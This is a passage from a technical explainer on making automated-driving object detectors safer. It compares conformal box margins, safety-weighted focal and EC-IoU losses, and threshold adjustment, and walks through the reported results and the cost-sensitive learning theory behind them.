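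| Detector | Average enlargement | Loss on test images |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5m, as published | No valid setting | – |
| DETR, as published | No valid setting | – |
| DiffusionDet, as published | 3.2 | 0.10 |
| YOLOv5m, after further training on signals | 13.1 | 0.10 |
| DETR, after further training on signals | 3.4 | 0.12 |

Two detectors could not reach the limit because they too often returned no box for an image that contained a signal. The loss on such an image is 1 however much the other boxes grow. The method does at least reveal objects that the detector never proposed, which D-ECE cannot do. DETR's loss of 0.12 is consistent with the guarantee, which applies only on average.

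YOLOv5m had no valid setting when the guarantee covered missed signals. Andéol and colleagues also used a simpler procedure that considers only boxes already matched to a signal, and YOLOv5m did best under it. It needed an enlargement of only 1.35 before the further training because it returned few boxes and placed them accurately.

Enlarging a box by a factor of three or more in each direction may be acceptable if another program then examines the enlarged area, but it would help little in deciding which track a signal belongs to. When the loss was instead the share of each signal's area left uncovered, DiffusionDet's boxes had to be enlarged by a factor of only 1.6. *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control* (2025) first sets the confidence threshold to limit missed objects, rather than fixing it in advance. It then sets the box margins and the class labels, and each step has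 its own permitted error rate.

The railway images probably make the assumption of exchangeability look safer than it would be in service. Each line supplied about 83 images, and Andéol and colleagues do not mention keeping each line's images together when they divided the data. If they split them up, the detectors were tested on lines that also supplied calibration images, and they might exceed the limit on a new line.

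A permitted risk of 10% is also far from any of the error budgets above. Andéol and colleagues think conformal prediction alone is unlikely to reach a low enough risk, and the formula shows one reason. Even if the detector makes no errors on the calibration set, $B/(n+1)$ must not exceed $\alpha$. For a limit of one failure in two million encounters, engineers would need almost two million labelled encounters with no misses.

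## Training losses that weight dangerous errors more

Thresholds, calibration and conformal margins all adjust a network after training, but developers can also change what the network learns. During training, a program computes the loss, a measure of how wrong the network's outputs are on a batch of labelled images, and changes the network's parameters slightly in the direction that lowers it. If errors on dangerous objects add more to the loss, the trained network should make fewer of them but be somewhat less accurate elsewhere.

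### How a detector's loss is built

Liao and colleagues explain that a detector's loss generally has a classification part and a box part. The classification part covers every candidate position in the image, most of which are background. The box part covers only candidates on labelled objects, and penalises either errors in position, size and heading or too little overlap with the true box.

If the network gives a real pedestrian a probability of $p$, the basic classification loss, called cross-entropy, is $-\ln p$. This loss is 0.01 when $p$ is 0.99 and 2.3 when $p$ is 0.1. Adding a safety weight to the classification loss should reduce missed detections, and adding one to the bounding-box loss should make the predicted boxes safer.

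Weighted losses are older than this use of them. With class weighting, developers multiply the loss on every example of a class by a constant, usually because the class is rare. In 2017 the designers of the detector RetinaNet introduced focal loss, which weights examples by difficulty:

$$FL=-\alpha(1-p)^{\gamma}\ln p,$$

where $p$ is the probability the network gives to the right answer, $\alpha$ is a constant and $\gamma$ is usually 2. Suppose an image has 10,000 background candidates that the network judges correctly at 0.99, and one pedestrian at 0.1. Under cross-entropy, the background adds 100 to the loss and the pedestrian 2.3, so training mostly polishes the background. Under focal loss without $\alpha$, the figures are 0.01 and 1.9. A later variant adjusts $\gamma$ for each class to help rare ones. None of these weights depends on whether the car could hit the pedestrian.

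### A weight for each pedestrian

Lyssenko, Pimplikar and colleagues (2024), in *A Safety-Adapted Loss for Pedestrian Detection in Automated Driving*, give each pedestrian a weight based on criticality. They calculate the area the pedestrian could reach by each moment and the area the car could reach along its lane. The earliest time $t$ at which the two areas overlap is the worst-case time to collision. With $d$ as the distance to the pedestrian, and $T$ and $D$ as the limits beyond which time and distance no longer count,

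$$\kappa_c=1-\frac{t^2}{T^2},\qquad \kappa_d=1-\frac{d^2}{D^2},\qquad \kappa=\tfrac{1}{3}(2\kappa_c+\kappa_d).$$

With invented limits of 4 s and 40 m, a pedestrian 10 m away with a worst-case collision time of 2 s has a $\kappa$ of 0.81. The distance term is needed for slow cars. A crawling car can reach so little road that a pedestrian 3 m away may have no collision time below the limit, but the distance term alone still gives a $\kappa$ of 0.33.

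The weight does not simply multiply the loss. It lowers the exponent of focal loss:

$$FL_{\kappa}=-\alpha(1-p)^{\gamma-\kappa}\ln p.$$

This is the ordinary focal loss divided by $(1-p)^{\kappa}$, so the increase depends on how confident the network is. The table compares a harmless pedestrian with one of maximum criticality and leaves out $\alpha$. The last column gives the change in the slope of the loss, which determines how strongly a training step raises the network's score for that pedestrian.

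| Network's probability | Loss at $\kappa=0$ | Loss at $\kappa=1$ | Change in slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.87 | 2.07 | 8% weaker |
| 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.35 | 42% stronger |
| 0.9 | 0.001 | 0.011 | 6.7 times as strong |

Below a probability of about 0.24, the slope is slightly shallower than under ordinary focal loss. The new loss therefore mainly affects training on critical pedestrians whom the network has partly recognised, and has little effect on those it misses. A plain multiplier would steepen the slope for both.

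### What changed for critical pedestrians

Lyssenko and colleagues tested the loss on two camera detectors, RetinaNet and FCOS. They trained both on the labelled images of nuImages, then for about four more passes through the front-camera images of the related nuScenes dataset. They called a pedestrian critical if the distance was at most 20 m and the worst-case time was under 1.7 s, roughly the time a car needs to brake from 30 mph. They called pedestrians within 20 m with a longer time potentially critical.

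| Detector and loss | Recall, critical | Recall, potentially critical | Recall, others | AP | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RetinaNet, focal loss | 0.881 | 0.790 | 0.441 | 0.441 | 0.782 |
| RetinaNet, $\gamma=1$ for everything | 0.899 | 0.775 | 0.411 | 0.429 | 0.830 |
| RetinaNet, safety-adapted | 0.906 | 0.803 | 0.433 | 0.440 | 0.778 |
| FCOS, focal loss | 0.918 | 0.879 | 0.649 | 0.476 | 0.316 |
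| FCOS, $\gamma=1$ for everything | 0.830 | 0.796 | 0.535 | 0.457 | 0.320 |
| FCOS, safety-adapted | 0.950 | 0.878 | 0.644 | 0.474 | 0.322 |

Recall on critical pedestrians rose by 2.5 points for RetinaNet and 3.2 for FCOS, and the other scores barely changed. The validation set has only 159 critical pedestrians, about 2% of the total. RetinaNet found 144 of them, up from 140, and FCOS found 151, up from 146. Even if FCOS lost none that it had found before, five differences would all favor the same version by chance one time in 16. The 159 are also labels in separate frames, so some are probably the same person labeled again half a second later.

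RetinaNet got most of the gain without using criticality. With $\gamma$ lowered to 1 for every object, it found 143 critical pedestrians, one fewer than with the safety-adapted loss. The same change made critical recall much worse for FCOS, so the individual weights mattered for that detector.

The choice of weight also affected false alarms. When Lyssenko and colleagues weighted errors by distance alone, critical recall stayed the same for both detectors, but precision fell from 0.778 to 0.721 for RetinaNet and from 0.322 to 0.291 for FCOS. RetinaNet therefore produced about a third more false alarms per correct box. They could not tell how many false alarms were near the car, because they had no 3D positions for them, and they left dangerous false alarms to future work.

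### Boxes that cover the near side

Changing the classification part does nothing for a box that the network puts in the wrong place. The researchers behind USC, the score for safely placed boxes, have worked on the box part since 2022. Their first version mixes an ordinary box loss $L_{acc}$ with the share of the true object that the predicted box $P$ leaves uncovered:

$$L=\lambda\left(1-\frac{|P\cap G|}{|G|}\right)+(1-\lambda)L_{acc},$$

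with $G$ as the true box and $\lambda$ set to 0.2. The ordinary loss is necessary because a huge box around the whole scene would cover everything. On a small sample of nuScenes and on simulated parking scenes, Liao and colleagues found that a camera detector trained this way produced fewer unsafe boxes at similar accuracy. They left open whether the whole vehicle would be safer.

The formula treats all sides of an object alike, so a box that covers only the far half of a car scores the same as one that covers the near half. Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *EC-IoU*, corrected this by weighting each point of the true box by its closeness to the vehicle. With $\rho$ as the distance from the vehicle, the weight of a point is

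$$\omega(x,y)=\left[\frac{\rho(\text{centre of the object})}{\rho(x,y)}\right]^{\alpha}.$$

Here $\alpha$ sets how strongly the near side counts and is unrelated to the constant in focal loss. Writing $|\cdot|_\omega$ for an area weighted this way, the score is

$$\text{EC-IoU}=\frac{|P\cap G|_\omega}{|G|_\omega+|P|-|P\cap G|},$$

and the loss is 1 minus this score. A perfect fit is the only box that scores 1, so the loss does not reward oversized boxes.

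For a car 4 m long whose centre is 10 m ahead, a box of the right size has an ordinary IoU of 0.60 whether it is 1 m too close or 1 m too far. With $\alpha=4$, and counting only points along the centre line, the near box scores 0.72 and the far one 0.47. If the car is 50 m away, the scores are 0.62 and 0.58, so the preference for the near box weakens with distance.

On KITTI, Liao and colleagues trained the camera detector PGD for six more passes with either the ordinary IoU loss or the EC-IoU loss. Its mean average precision (mAP) rose from 5.93 to 7.21 with ordinary IoU and to 7.42 with EC-IoU. When they also used EC-IoU to match boxes with objects, the resulting safety-oriented score rose from 7.23 to 9.36 with ordinary IoU and to 10.07 with EC-IoU. The ordinary loss achieved three quarters of the gain to 10.07, so the near-side weighting added little by comparison. Each figure is the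 best of ten runs, which favours a loss whose results vary more. For pedestrians, the safety-oriented score fell from 5.59 before the extra training to 5.26. Liao and colleagues suspect this is because pedestrians are small and KITTI has few of them (4,487, compared with 28,742 cars).

*Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* repeated the comparison in 2026 on nuScenes, averaging three runs per setting. PGD's mAP rose from 46.86 to 47.62 and its NDS-USC from 64.19 to 65.36. The detector PETR's NDS-USC rose less, from 64.10 to 64.79. These gains are small, but they did not reduce accuracy.

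### What happened to collisions

The 2026 paper also tested the EC-IoU loss in SparseDrive, the end-to-end network described earlier, and reported averages over ten training runs. The share of planned paths that hit another road user fell from 0.111% to 0.078%, a reduction of nearly 30%. Detection became slightly worse, with the average nuScenes Detection Score falling from 52.43 to 51.46. A safety weight should favor fewer collisions over a higher detection score if the network cannot improve both.

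The test used recorded nuScenes drives, so other road users followed their recorded paths whatever the network planned. The validation recordings have about 6,000 labelled moments, so the two rates correspond to roughly seven and five collisions per run. In the simulated crashes described earlier, SparseDrive had nearly always detected the other vehicle, and a detection loss cannot correct the planner's errors.

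The closed-loop evidence comes from the related task of predicting where pedestrians will walk. McAllister and colleagues weighted each pedestrian's prediction error by its effect on the car's controls and drove 100 episodes in the CARLA simulator. The car had 11 collisions with equal weights and one with the best version of their weights, although the best version's average prediction error was slightly worse (2.14 m against 2.09 m). Chance alone is unlikely to explain such a large drop, but other versions of the weights gave seven and nine collisions. A predictor given the exact model of how the simulated pedestrians choose their movements had two, so the result of one collision was probably partly luck. Nobody in these studies has run the same test on a weighted detection loss.

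### Why a weight may be unnecessary

There is an old argument that weighting the loss achieves nothing that a threshold could not. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, starts from the rule that the best decision is the one with the lowest expected cost, given the true probabilities. Suppose the loss on real objects has a weight of $w$, and a candidate has a true probability $p$ of being one. The network lowers its average loss most by reporting the $q$ that minimises

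$$-w\,p\ln q-(1-p)\ln(1-q),\qquad\text{which is}\qquad q=\frac{wp}{wp+1-p}.$$

With a weight of 99 and a true probability of 0.01, $q$ is exactly 0.5. A network trained with that weight and a threshold of 0.5 therefore makes the same decisions as an unweighted network with a threshold of 0.01. Elkan proves the corresponding result for changing the share of negative examples in the training set, so keeping one background example in 99 would have the same effect here.

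The two methods also agree when one class is rare. *On the Statistical Consistency of Algorithms for Binary Classification under Class Imbalance* (Menon, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2013) proves that balanced losses and a suitable threshold on estimated probabilities both approach the best achievable average of the accuracies on the two classes as data accumulate.

The argument assumes that the unweighted network has learned the true probabilities. A network that is too simple for the task, or was trained on too few examples, cannot learn them, and the weights then influence where its errors fall. *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (Byrd and Lipton, 2018) gives the example of fitting a straight line to curved data, where heavier weights on some points pull the line towards them.

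Elkan's argument also does not cover the box part of the loss, since a box has no probability to compare with a threshold. The nearest equivalent to changing the threshold is to enlarge the predicted boxes or move them towards the vehicle, as the conformal methods do for railway signals. This takes less computation than retraining, but it adjusts accurate and inaccurate boxes alike.

### Why a weight may fade

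Large networks can often classify every training example correctly, which leaves no trade-off between errors for the loss weights to affect. Byrd and Lipton trained networks to tell cats from dogs, with loss weights ranging from 256:1 in favour of one class to 256:1 in favour of the other. The weights changed the results early in training, but the effect was gone after 1,000 passes through the data. When they took a majority vote of nine runs at each weighting, the votes for different weightings agreed on 82% of test images. Networks trained with the same weighting but different random starting points agreed on 78%.

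The reason lies in the shape of cross-entropy. Once an example is on the correct side by a margin $m$ in the network's raw score, its loss is about $e^{-m}$. With a weight of $w$ it becomes

$$w\,e^{-m}=e^{-(m-\ln w)},$$

so a weight of 256 has the same effect as reducing the margin by 5.5. Margins keep growing as training continues, and 5.5 matters less and less.

Byrd and Lipton restored part of the weighting's effect with L2 regularisation, which penalises large parameters and so keeps margins from growing, and with batch normalisation, which rescales the values inside the network. Dropout, which randomly switches off units, did not help. Byrd and Lipton object that with L2 regularisation, the strength of the weighting depends on a penalty unrelated to danger.

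Later work mostly supports them. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) derives the fading mathematically and extends the theory to performance on new data. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) repeats several of the experiments with the same outcome. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) lists early stopping as one way to preserve the effect and describes importance tempering, an alternative designed for networks with more parameters than they need.

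Detectors may be less affected, because developers usually stop training well before the network fits all the training data. In the studies above, training with the safety loss lasted about four to twenty passes, and FCOS still missed a third of the harmless pedestrians. However, the effect of the weight then depends on when training stops.

The safety-adapted focal loss may also resist fading because of its form. At large margins $m$, ordinary focal loss with $\gamma=2$ shrinks like $e^{-3m}$, while the version for a fully critical pedestrian shrinks like $e^{-2m}$, and this difference in decay rate persists as margins grow. This is a prediction from the formula, and Byrd and Lipton tested only constant weights.

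### Thresholds, data and calibration instead

The formula for $q$ also shows how weighting distorts confidence. With a weight of 10, a box with a true probability of 0.05 gets a confidence of 0.34. A vehicle that treats this as a probability will brake for many things that are not there. Developers can undo the distortion if they know the weight:

$$p=\frac{q}{q+w(1-q)}.$$

In the pedestrian loss, the weight varies from person to person and acts through the exponent, so no single formula can reverse its effect on the scores. Developers would have to recalibrate the scores on new labelled images, separately for near and distant boxes. Recalibration would correct the scores but would not recover any pedestrians the detector missed.

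Moving the threshold does not change the probabilities or require retraining. The vehicle can also adjust the threshold to the traffic, whereas a weighted loss fixes the costs during training. *How to deal with the case when one class is rare?* (Elkan, 2001) summarises Elkan's work with Bianca Zadrozny on costs that differ between examples, where the system has to estimate both the cost and the probability for each new example. To estimate the cost, a car would need a rough distance and speed for each doubtful box, which it usually has.

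A fair baseline for the safety-adapted loss would be an ordinary detector with a lower confidence threshold for boxes near the car, which Lyssenko and colleagues did not test. Provost (2001), in *Provost on dealing with the case when one class is rare*, made a similar complaint about experiments in which researchers changed the class balance without recalculating the threshold. Lowering the threshold only for nearby boxes might explain the FCOS result. Lowering it for the whole image would not, because precision rose slightly along with recall on critical pedestrians.

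Neither a threshold nor a weight gives the network new information. nuScenes has 700 training scenes and 150 for validation, so its training set probably has only about 740 critical pedestrians by the definition above. Weighting them heavily gives the same 740 examples more influence on training. It also makes training noisier. If 2% of 10,000 pedestrians have a weight of 10 and the rest have a weight of 1, the weighted average loss fluctuates as much as an unweighted average over about 4,700 pedestrians.

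New recordings of dangerous encounters add shapes, clothes and lighting that are missing from the training data. A KDnuggets post (2001) reports that for a data set of fixed size, roughly equal numbers of the two classes generally give the best ranking of examples. That supports spending a limited labelling budget on rare cases, although the post also expresses the view that using all available data is best in theory. Like class weights, changing the class mix changes the predicted probabilities, so developers need to recalibrate them afterwards.

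Real near misses are scarce, and some researchers now both weight the loss and add dangerous examples to the training data. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) describes a network that generates driving videos. When all parts of the image had equal weight, the background dominated training, so the developers gave more weight to the regions around other road users and added videos of accidents. The paper reports that the two changes together taught the network how collisions and near misses unfold, but it does not show how much the weighting contributed.

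For a detector that already exists, the easiest experiment is to lower the confidence threshold near the car. If the missed pedestrians then appear, retraining may be unnecessary. If the network assigns them almost no confidence, the safety-adapted loss is also unlikely to help much, because the extra gradient it adds is weakest for those pedestrians. Detecting them calls for new training examples or another sensor.
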